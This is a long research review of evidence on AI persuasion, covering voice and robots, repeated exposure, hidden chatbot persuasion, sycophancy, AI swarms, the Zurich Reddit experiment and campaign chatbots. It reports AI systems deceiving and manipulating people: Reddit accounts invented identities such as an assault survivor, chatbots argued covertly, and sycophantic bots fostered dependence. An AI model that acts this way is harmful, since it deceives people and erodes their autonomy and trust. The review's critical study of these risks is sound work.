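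The celebrity avatars in the whale trial are only weak evidence on this. The likenesses of Thunberg and Watson did not clearly change more product choices than the unnamed woman, which suggests a famous face and voice added little. But the researchers had told participants that these were AI simulations and neither woman had endorsed them. A scammer imitating someone's child would not disclose the simulation, and most people trust their own child more than a celebrity.

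Researchers could test the effect of a familiar voice without real fraud. They could recruit pairs of friends and, with consent, clone one friend's voice. The other friend would know that a simulated call might come in the next month, but not when or in whose voice. The caller would make a harmless request, such as to read out a made-up code, in either the friend's voice or a stranger's. The difference in how many people complied would show how much the familiar voice added. That difference would probably be smaller than in a real scam, because everyone would have been warned.

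### Robots in the room

Robots add a physical body, and older research gives some reason to think this matters. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), people were more likely to follow a robot's unusual request to put books in a rubbish bin when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on live video. *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that robots tended to be more persuasive in person than on a screen.

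These experiments are more than a decade old, and most had only dozens of participants. The robots also couldn't hold an open-ended argument as a modern language model can. People may go along with a strange request because a novel machine is standing in front of them, and the novelty might wear off after a week. Their compliance may therefore be weak evidence about whether a household robot could change their politics.

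Researchers have since connected language models to robots. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) reports a preliminary study with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and proposes a framework for larger experiments. People generally liked talking to the robot and seemed especially impressed by its gestures and voice. It stayed positive and complimented people whether or not they followed its suggestions. But Frantzi and colleagues' results show that people's ratings of a conversation may not match its effect on them.

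Giving an agent a visible body doesn't always help, either. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an experiment in an immersive environment in which an agent with a body felt more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. They also note that reviews show no consistent advantage across tasks for agents with a visible form.

### A test that would isolate the medium

To find out what a medium contributes, researchers would need to keep everything else the same. They could give one model a single goal, such as increasing support for a policy, with the same instructions and facts in every group. They would then randomly assign participants to one of four versions:

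1. typed text at the model's usual speed and length
2. typed text that appears at the speed of speech, with replies as short as spoken ones
3. the same kind of reply in a voice
4. the same voice with a face on the screen

A fifth group could talk to a robot with the same voice and face. All participants would speak rather than type, because otherwise people in the voice groups might say more and give the model more information to use. Each medium would also need a comparison group that talked about a neutral topic, in case the medium alone affected people's answers.

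The second version is the most important addition, because it separates the cost of slow delivery from the benefit of a voice. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Version | Treatment effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Typed, usual speed | 14 |
| Typed, speed of speech | 11 |
| Voice | 13 |
| Voice and face | 14 |

Here, slower delivery subtracts 3 points, the voice adds 2 and the face adds 1. If researchers compared only the first and last versions, they would find no difference and might conclude that the medium didn't matter, even though the voice and face had offset the loss from slower delivery.

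The trial would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points, if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Adjusting for people's first ratings could reduce this to around 900, but the whale trial had fewer than 100 people in most of its groups.

Researchers should also run a less controlled version that lets the model use the strengths of each medium. The typed model could send long lists of facts, and the voice model could use emotion and respond to interruptions. This version wouldn't show which feature caused a difference, but it would give a better idea of the risk, because a campaign or a fraudster would have no reason to restrict the model. If participants could also leave at any time without losing their payment, researchers could see which medium held their attention.

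None of the experiments described here meets these conditions with a current frontier model. Until one does, evaluators who have tested a model only in text should say that their result applies only to text, and should test the voice version separately before calling it safe.

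## Repeated contact and effects that build up

Most of the experiments so far measured the effect of one conversation, or of a few on the same day. Many people talk to a chatbot every day for months, and critics of persuasion tests often argue that small effects add up over that time. This could happen in four ways:

- **Repetition:** a person hears the same case again and again, and each conversation adds to what remains of the earlier ones.
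- **Trust and memory:** the person comes to trust the chatbot, or the chatbot learns about the person, so later arguments work better than early ones.
- **Feedback:** the chatbot adapts to the person's views while the person adapts to the chatbot's, and both drift further in the same direction.
- **Spread:** people who change their minds influence others, or many AI-run accounts target the same group.

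Researchers have some measurements of repetition, trust and feedback, but hardly any of spread.

### A simple model

A hypothetical calculation shows when effects would build up a lot. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month. Each conversation moves them by e points, and a share r of any earlier shift remains a month later. The total shift is e + re after two conversations and e + re + r²e after three. Over time it approaches e/(1 - r), which is much larger than e when r is close to 1.

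With e = 10 and r = 0.4, the total levels off near 17 points. At that point, the 60% that fades each month is about 10 points, the same amount that the next conversation adds. The table shows the total just after each conversation under four assumptions.

| Assumption | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% remains after a month | 10 | 14 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
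| 80% remains | 10 | 18 | 24.4 | 36.9 | 50 |
| 40% remains, trust grows | 10 | 16 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 25 |
| 40% remains, interest fades | 10 | 12 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 0 |

In the row for growing trust, each point of existing shift makes the next conversation 0.2 points more effective, which raises the limit from 17 to 25. The total would grow without limit only if the share that remains and the gain from trust added up to at least 1. If 40% of the shift remains, each existing point would have to add at least 0.6 points to the next conversation.

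Boredom and suspicion, by contrast, make later conversations less persuasive. In the last row, each conversation is 20% less effective than the one before, and the total starts to fall after the second month even though the conversations continue. Something like this happened in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, where Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank with each question.

### How much of an effect lasts

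Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the first of their 2025 studies one month later. They found that 36% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another, so the model's figure of 40% is realistic for British policy issues.

The election experiments had similar results. David Rand, a senior author of both projects, said that a third of the effect remained after a month in the United States and around half in Britain, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The British figure looks like it was rounded up from the 36 to 42% in the published study. In the American experiment, the chatbot had moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, so a little over 1 point would have remained after a month. If the model is right, the effect of having one such conversation every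 month would level off at about 6 points.

Some effects seem to last longer:

- In the 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the drop in conspiracy beliefs had not faded after two months.
- Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that conversations with AI reduced polarisation among Americans by 20 percentage points, with effects that persisted for a month.
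- *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that people were less confident in their political views for up to 21 days after talking to an AI.

Conspiracy beliefs may stay low because a fact that disproves a specific claim remains convincing, whereas someone with a new opinion on housing policy soon hears the opposing arguments again. Nobody knows whether a false belief would last as long, because researchers such as Costello and colleagues correct any false beliefs their studies create.

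An effect might also carry over to new subjects, a possibility the model leaves out. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The results suggest that a single conversation could make people less receptive to conspiracy theories about later events.

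The model also uses a constant rate of fading for shifts in opinion, which is probably wrong. In the 2026 debater experiments, about 1.9 points of the original 13-point shift remained after five to ten months. If 60% of the remaining shift had faded each month, only about 0.1 points would have been left after five months. Fading seems to slow down over time, so a small part of each shift may be close to permanent.

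Effects would build up much more if part of each one never faded. Suppose that 1.5 of every 10 points never fade, while the rest fades fast enough that 4 points remain after a month. After a year of monthly conversations, the total would be about 30 points instead of 17, and it would still be growing by 1.5 points a month. That assumes the twelfth conversation adds as much as the first, which no experiment has tested and which is doubtful if the chatbot repeats itself.

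### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports the most direct test of slow, hidden influence on political opinions. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
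- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to increases of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people who sided with the chatbot.

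The open conversation was about as persuasive as earlier work would predict. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations is 9 points, close to the 9.4 points in the 2025 British experiments. The hidden arguments therefore probably didn't fail because the participants were unusually hard to persuade.

The effect of the hidden persuasion may be zero or somewhat larger than the estimate. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations before adjusting for earlier opinions. Even at the top of that range, eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have shifted opinions only a third as much as one open conversation.

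More time might not have increased the effect much either. If 40% of a shift remains after each month, a total shift of 0.034 after two months would level off at about 0.04. Even if nothing faded, the chatbot would need nearly two years to match the effect of the open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate AI persuasion's risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*, on an earlier paper by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, adds that people outside a study may be more sceptical of an AI than participants.

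Kalla's argument is convincing for ordinary chatbot use because the survey experiments don't measure how often people would discuss politics with a chatbot. Some of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 may also come from demand effects, which are more likely after an open attempt to persuade than after a hidden one.

The open conversation came at the end, so participants had little time to forget it, while some of the hidden arguments may have been weeks old. This timing favours the open conversation, but it can't explain the whole gap. If the open conversation's effect fell to 40% of its original size over a month, it would still be about 0.14, four times the hidden effect.

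### How far the result reaches

Whether the eight-week result applies to other subjects depends on how often participants brought up the policy. If a typical participant mentioned it once, the experiment mainly shows that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and a hidden agenda on a subject they raise every day might have a much larger effect. If they mentioned it 20 times and heard the opposing case each time, hidden arguments have little effect even in large numbers.

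To test whether the effects of a chatbot's arguments build up, researchers could randomly vary how often it argues when participants raise economic policy. Comparing participants who raised the topic often with those who raised it rarely wouldn't answer the question, because people who keep coming back to economic policy probably have firmer views on it.

The strength of each attempt also matters. Chatbots seem to persuade best by making many claims, but secrecy may limit this method, because a chatbot that suddenly listed 30 facts against a tax would reveal its intent. Orchinik and Rand's warning experiment suggested that people who don't suspect persuasion might change their views up to twice as much. Both findings could be right if each claim persuades more when its purpose is hidden, but the chatbot can make fewer claims without revealing that purpose.

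Dropout could raise or lower the estimate. If users who noticed the slant left without answering the final survey, the remaining participants would be the less suspicious ones, and the estimate would be too high. If those users stopped using the chatbot but still answered the survey, they would lower the average. The lower estimate would better predict the effect of a real campaign, which would lose those users too.

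An operator might also bring up the topic unprompted or target people who already agree. Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's view, but in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Finding almost no change in attitudes therefore doesn't rule out an effect on turnout or donations. If the 1-point shift is real, it could also matter in a very close referendum, though the experiment measured opinions on a policy and not votes.

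The result also provides little evidence about companionship, health or money, because people raise these subjects themselves. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for an opening, but somebody who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor or pay off a loan has already given it one.

*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) shows that such advice can change behaviour. About 4,000 Americans were randomly assigned to receive information about past inflation, talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes, do both or do neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their understanding of economics and their uncertainty about inflation largely unchanged. A survey of only people's beliefs about the economy would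 have missed most of this effect.

Another experiment on money found no such effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked participants how they would divide £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it in a lottery. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person did not change what they chose. The study had only about 140 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation. Advice might also have led some people to give more and others to give less, leaving the average the same.

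### Attachment and trust

If people grow fond of a chatbot, its later advice may influence them more than its early advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do grow fond of a chatbot. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

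The researchers made five versions of the model that differed in how relationship-seeking they were. They used a steering vector, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes and can strengthen or weaken a trait by degrees. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a model that could or could not draw on their earlier conversations.

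The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All the measures use a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference (points) | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
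| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusted for answers at the start |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 | Measured only at the end |

People liked the warm models less as time went on but became more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the sadness may not have built up steadily.

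People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking models and resisted the most relationship-seeking version. A developer may therefore not be able to keep increasing a chatbot's influence by making it friendlier.

Emotional conversations had a clearer effect on reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice. In the first week, people who discussed emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points. They were also more willing to share personal information, and that gap grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points. This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot's opportunities to influence people can grow with time.

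Most outcomes were the same whether or not the model could use earlier conversations, even though participants noticed the difference. Those whose model could use them rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the rest. Knowing about a user may matter more when a chatbot uses that knowledge to persuade, which these models were not instructed to do.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is the closest the study comes to persuasion. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. For them, the relationship-seeking models had no clear effect on this belief (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues think this shows that the belief changes only with repeated contact. But people in the four-week trial had talked to the model much more recently, so the single conversation may have had an effect that faded before the final questions.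 To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group whose only conversation came at the end of the month.

Neither this study nor the four-week comparison of text and voice ended with anyone arguing for a policy or recommending a product. Both suggest that attachment to a chatbot can grow. It is not yet known whether people who are sad to say goodbye to a chatbot are also easier for it to persuade.

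### Feedback between people and biased AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how a small bias can grow as it passes from people to an AI and back. Their first experiment used a task with known right answers:

1. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
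2. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on these answers. It chose "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Another 50 people judged 300 groups of faces. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Before they interacted with the AI, the people in the last step had no overall bias, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the interaction, they gave a first answer before seeing the AI's answer about the same faces. They chose "more sad" in 50.7% of these first answers at the beginning and 61.4% at the end, so they had absorbed the AI's bias and were not just deferring to it. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

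The AI exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were inconsistent. A system that can't find a reliable pattern can still score better by favouring the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3% bias, its bias stayed at 3%, but when they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every group as sad.

The experiment is strong evidence that people can learn a bias from repeated contact with an AI, but not that the bias runs away, because the participants moved towards the AI's 65% and never passed it. For the bias to keep growing, somebody would have to train the AI again on the new answers, which didn't happen in this experiment. People may also be much slower to absorb a bias about immigration than one about whether a blurred crowd of faces looks sad, in which they have no stake.

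### Chatbots that agree with their users

One fear about chatbots is that sycophancy, the tendency to affirm whatever a user thinks, could create a feedback loop. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, the user becomes more certain, and the chatbot then agrees with the stronger version. Some chat logs of delusional conversations look like this.

Controlled studies give some evidence for each half of the loop, though the effects are small or uncertain. For the chatbot's half, CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a Princeton University audit. In November 2026, 167 people in five American states asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same political questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated the slant of the answers.

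Memory changed ChatGPT's answers by 0.16 standard deviations more than they normally vary when someone repeats a question. The answers also leaned towards the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations, but that could have been chance, and they weren't more partisan overall. The analysis is preliminary, but if it holds up, ChatGPT adapts only slightly to its users' politics.

A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. The conversation also increased their trust in the AI and their dependence on it.

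Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether effects built up over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

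Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one made people more inclined to seek advice from AI relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. This difference appeared early and stayed about the same. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people.

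Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood by the AI grew over the three weeks. It rose a little with the neutral chatbot and faster with the sycophantic one. In Kirk and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants felt less understood over time. The two studies used different models, instructions and topics, so it isn't safe to generalize from either trend.

People's certainty in their own views stayed flat or fell slightly, and was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This counts against the idea of a loop that makes ordinary users steadily more convinced they are right. In the study of weakened political attitudes, an AI instructed to strengthen people's views also failed to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single sycophantic conversation made political views more extreme, but people can take a more extreme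 position without feeling more certain of it.

These averages could hide a few people who do spiral, and three weeks of scheduled conversations is far less contact than in some of the delusion cases. Resetting the chat each time also removed one way for a chatbot to agree with increasingly extreme versions of the same idea. People seem to like chatbots that agree with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A commercial chatbot that agreed too much might therefore keep its users for much longer than one that argued with them.

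### Swarms of AI accounts

A trial with one person and one chatbot can't measure influence that works through other people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns about groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them. Such a swarm might run hundreds of social media accounts that appear to belong to unconnected people. It could raise topics itself, and its target might never realise that the apparent consensus came from a single source.

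Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that generative tools let propagandists produce more material without losing credibility, and that people rate AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. Their conclusion that swarms could shift beliefs across a whole population is a forecast, and they accept that the final impact isn't settled. A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), applies the warning to democracy and development in Africa, which the main persuasion trials have not covered.

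A swarm of AI accounts may have less influence than expected. It still has to compete for attention, opponents can run swarms of their own, and people may care more about what their friends think than about what strangers post. Its operator would also need to keep hundreds of accounts consistent with each other, and one exposed account could make people suspicious of the rest.

How far a change of opinion spreads depends on how many other people each convert persuades. Suppose a swarm convinces 1,000 people directly. If each of them convinces 0.2 others on average, and those people do the same, the total is 1,250. If the figure is 0.8, the total is 5,000. At 1 or above, the opinion keeps spreading until there is no one left to reach.

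Nobody has measured this number for AI persuasion. The nearest evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments, which used mock social media posts and found that arguments for a theory had little effect on what people were willing to share. That suggests the number is low for conspiracy theories, although a swarm could post the claims itself.

An ordinary trial would also underestimate a chatbot's effect if its users went on to persuade people in the comparison group. If the chatbot moved its users by 5 points and they then moved their friends in the comparison group by 2, researchers would report an effect of 3 points instead of 5, and would miss the effect on the friends. To avoid this, they would have to randomise whole communities instead of individuals, which takes many more people.

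## What is seen outside experiments

AI swarms that sway whole communities have been predicted but not yet observed, though one research team has run about 30 AI accounts among people who did not know they were in a study. The other evidence from everyday life comes from election campaigns, propaganda operations and the chatbots people already use. Several commentators think this evidence shows that experiments exaggerate AI's influence.

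### A secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that also gave OpenAI's ChangeMyView test its name. They told neither the moderators nor the users. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes the procedure:

1. The researchers collected new posts, leaving out any that required knowledge of events after 2023.
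2. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the model saw only the post. For a personalised one, it also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their Reddit history. A "community aligned" reply came from a model trained on comments that had already changed somebody's view on the forum.
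3. The system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge chose a winner through a knockout tournament.
4. One of the accounts posted the winning draft, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed all the comments for harmful content.

Posters on the forum can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The table shows how often each kind of reply earned one.

| Source of reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
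|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised replies had a higher success rate than about 98% of the forum's experts, meaning active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. But the personalised replies did little better than the generic ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the British experiments of 2025, adding a few personal details also made little difference.

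The comparison with human users is less reliable than the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply, because the researchers randomised only the AI replies. Human users chose which posts to answer, and few would have written 16 drafts first, as the AI did. The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they commented on, because the others were no longer on the forum. If the three groups were about equal in size, those 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Even if the AI had earned none on the missing posts, its overall rate would have been about 7%, still more than double the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, a rate of about 8%.

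### False identities and an unpublished paper

According to the forum's moderators, the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The AI claimed an identity for itself in 43% of them, appealed to personal experience in 65% and claimed formal credentials in only 4%.

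Those invented experiences may have helped it persuade people, but the team didn't randomly vary whether the AI lied, so the size of any effect is unknown. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the AI relied more on outside sources than human users did, and less on personal experience. It may therefore have succeeded partly by supplying facts, which is also what made chatbots persuasive in the paid trials.

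The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators made it public on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university and asked the team not to publish. The forum's rules banned bots and undisclosed AI comments. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, a university spokesperson said that an ethics committee had advised the team to comply fully with the platform's rules, but that this advice was not legally binding. The spokesperson also said the researchers had decided for themselves not to publish. The main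 public record of the results is therefore a short summary that the team wrote while the experiment was still running.

### What a delta measures

A study with informed consent could not have produced this evidence. The posters weren't paid, had chosen the topics themselves and didn't know that anyone was studying them, so they had no reason to give answers that would please a researcher. The team reported that no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments, though Reddit later said it had been able to detect many of the accounts.

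The forum is still an unusually easy place to change minds. *Winning Arguments* (2016), an earlier study of the forum, quotes its invitation to people who "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". People who post there have asked for counter-arguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

A delta also doesn't show how far someone's view moved. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that a poster may have abandoned the original view, qualified it or merely conceded a good point. In an example from the Zurich summary, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects awarded a delta to the argument that all teachers should earn more. That person could still have believed that physics teachers should earn the most. A delta is also a public courtesy that people may give to reward effort. The researchers didn't check whether any change lasted.

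### The case that experiments overstate AI's influence

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI can beat champion debaters in a study but argues that this does not carry over to ordinary life. People in experiments have agreed to read long messages full of information, and they may not hold their views very firmly. Outside experiments, a campaign has to reach people who are busy, suspicious or already committed. Tadepalli says that we don't see the effects in elections and on social media that we would expect if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments.

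Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy, getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The article cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could then persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That saving would be useful but not revolutionary, and the estimate depends on persuasion rates from experiments.

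Linch (2026) places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch gives the apparent lack of effects in the world more weight than the experiments, though with "moderate uncertainty". This judgement covers a very broad set of skills, including building relationships and creating mass movements, so it doesn't contradict a finding that AI wins short debates.

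Linch also thinks that some tests understate what AI can do. OpenAI's graders put GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of Reddit replies, while the Zurich accounts reached about the 98th. But the Zurich team also used models from Anthropic and Meta, selected the best of 16 drafts, let the AI lie about who it was, and counted deltas instead of graders' opinions. Any of these differences may explain the higher score.

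In Kalla's eight-week experiment, hidden arguments barely moved political views. This is the strongest support for the sceptics because the experiment measured influence in ordinary chatbot use and, unlike the evidence from campaigns, had a comparison group.

### The arithmetic of reach

A simple formula connects an experimental result to its effect on a whole population:

**population effect = share reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × retention**

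If a campaign texts every voter, 1.7% of them engage with its chatbot, and the conversation moves those people by 10 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.017 × 10, or 0.17 points. If 40% of that shift remains a month later, as in the British experiments, the average falls to about 0.07 points. With phone numbers for only half the voters, the campaign would produce an average shift of about 0.03 points after a month.

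An effect of ten points may also be too large to assume for an election, since the chatbots in the American experiment moved opposing voters by only about 2 to 4 points. If the effect were 4 points, the text campaign would move the average voter by about 0.07 points before any of the effect faded.

The formula assumes that people who answer a campaign's texts are as easy to persuade as paid volunteers. They may be easier to persuade because they chose to talk, or harder if most of them already support the campaign. The formula also counts only people who engage, although an unwanted text could annoy someone who never replies.

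A small average can still matter in a close race. Among a million voters, 1.7% is 17,000 conversations. If one in 20 of those people switched from one candidate to the other, 850 votes would change sides, shifting the margin by 1,700. The formula also leaves out any votes a campaign gains by getting its own supporters to turn out.

### Chatbots that text voters

The 1.7% comes from one congressional campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, sent 23,000 AI texts and that about 400 people talked with the chatbot. Parsi said his campaign told voters at the start that they were talking to a chatbot, which may have put some of them off.

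Tadepalli adds that 10 to 20% of the people who responded to this campaign stayed for an hour or more. In the CBS report, that figure is a general claim by Marty Santalucia, whose firm, Vector Political, sells AI texting to campaigns, and not a result from Parsi's campaign. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), the 10 to 20% are people who exchange at least ten texts. Somebody could exchange ten texts in a few minutes, or spread a handful of replies over an hour while doing other things, so neither version shows how much attention people paid.

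KERA News also gives a higher response rate of about 5 to 10%. With a 10% response rate and a 10-point effect, a campaign that texted everyone would move the average voter by 1 point, six times the earlier estimate. But Santalucia told CBS that the firm had sent more than 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, about 1.2 per 100 texts. Both rates could be right if the firm texts the same people several times, or if many replies are a single word. Going by these totals, Parsi's 1.7% does not seem unusually low.

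Few people seem to have welcomed AI phone calls. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* describes a 2024 congressional campaign whose AI made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI. Voice technology has improved a lot since then, but that doesn't help if people hang up because they don't want to talk to a machine.

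These reports are good evidence that most people ignore campaign chatbots, but they don't show how much the conversations changed the views of people who stayed, because nobody compared those people with similar voters who received no text. A campaign could find out cheaply by texting a random half of its list and surveying both halves, or checking public records of who voted.

### AI advertisements and the polls

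Campaigns spent far more on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterms than in any earlier election. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in 2024. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 AI ads by early September 2026, costing just under $80 million. Republican candidates or their allies paid 83% of that. By October, the project had found 220 ads worth more than $137 million, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). Tadepalli gives a later total of at least $187 million, about 90% of it Republican.

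These figures are all probably undercounts, since campaigns often don't disclose that they used AI. They are also a poor measure of spending on AI persuasion, because they include the full estimated cost of showing an ad even if AI supplied only part of the picture. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), an article by members of the project, describes the ads as ranging from fake footage of famous politicians to subtle improvements to ordinary images.

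An AI-made ad is also very different from a conversation with a chatbot. It can't answer a viewer's objections or supply facts on request, and everyone sees the same film. If these ads failed, that would suggest that cheap synthetic video doesn't win elections, but it would be weak evidence about chatbots that argue with people one at a time.

Tadepalli also argues that if AI advertising had worked, Republicans, who did most of it, should have gained support late in the campaign and beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about 4 points in key races. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) confirms this number. It found that polls had understated the Democratic margin by an average of about 4 points across 27 races for governor and the Senate.

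But that conclusion doesn't follow, because a polling error can have many causes. Pew Research Center considers it far too early to identify the causes of this one. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) attributes most of the miss to pollsters' models of who would vote. If that is right, the error is mainly evidence about who voted, not about whose minds ads changed. Moreover, a poll taken after an ad airs should pick up any change the ad caused, so even a successful campaign need not leave a gap between the polls and the result.

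The election result can't settle the question either. Voters were deeply dissatisfied with Trump, and Republicans might have lost by more without their ads. Democrats also used AI, including for many of the text conversations that CBS described, so effects on the two sides could have cancelled out. An effect as small as 0.17 points would be too small to detect among polling errors of several points. Even a randomised trial would need about 340,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. The election is evidence against an enormous Republican advantage from AI, but not against a small effect or a large one in a few places.

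### Propaganda operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on propagandists who used ChatGPT to write posts and comments. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. The scale runs from posts that stay within one community on one platform to campaigns that provoke a government response or a call for violence. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

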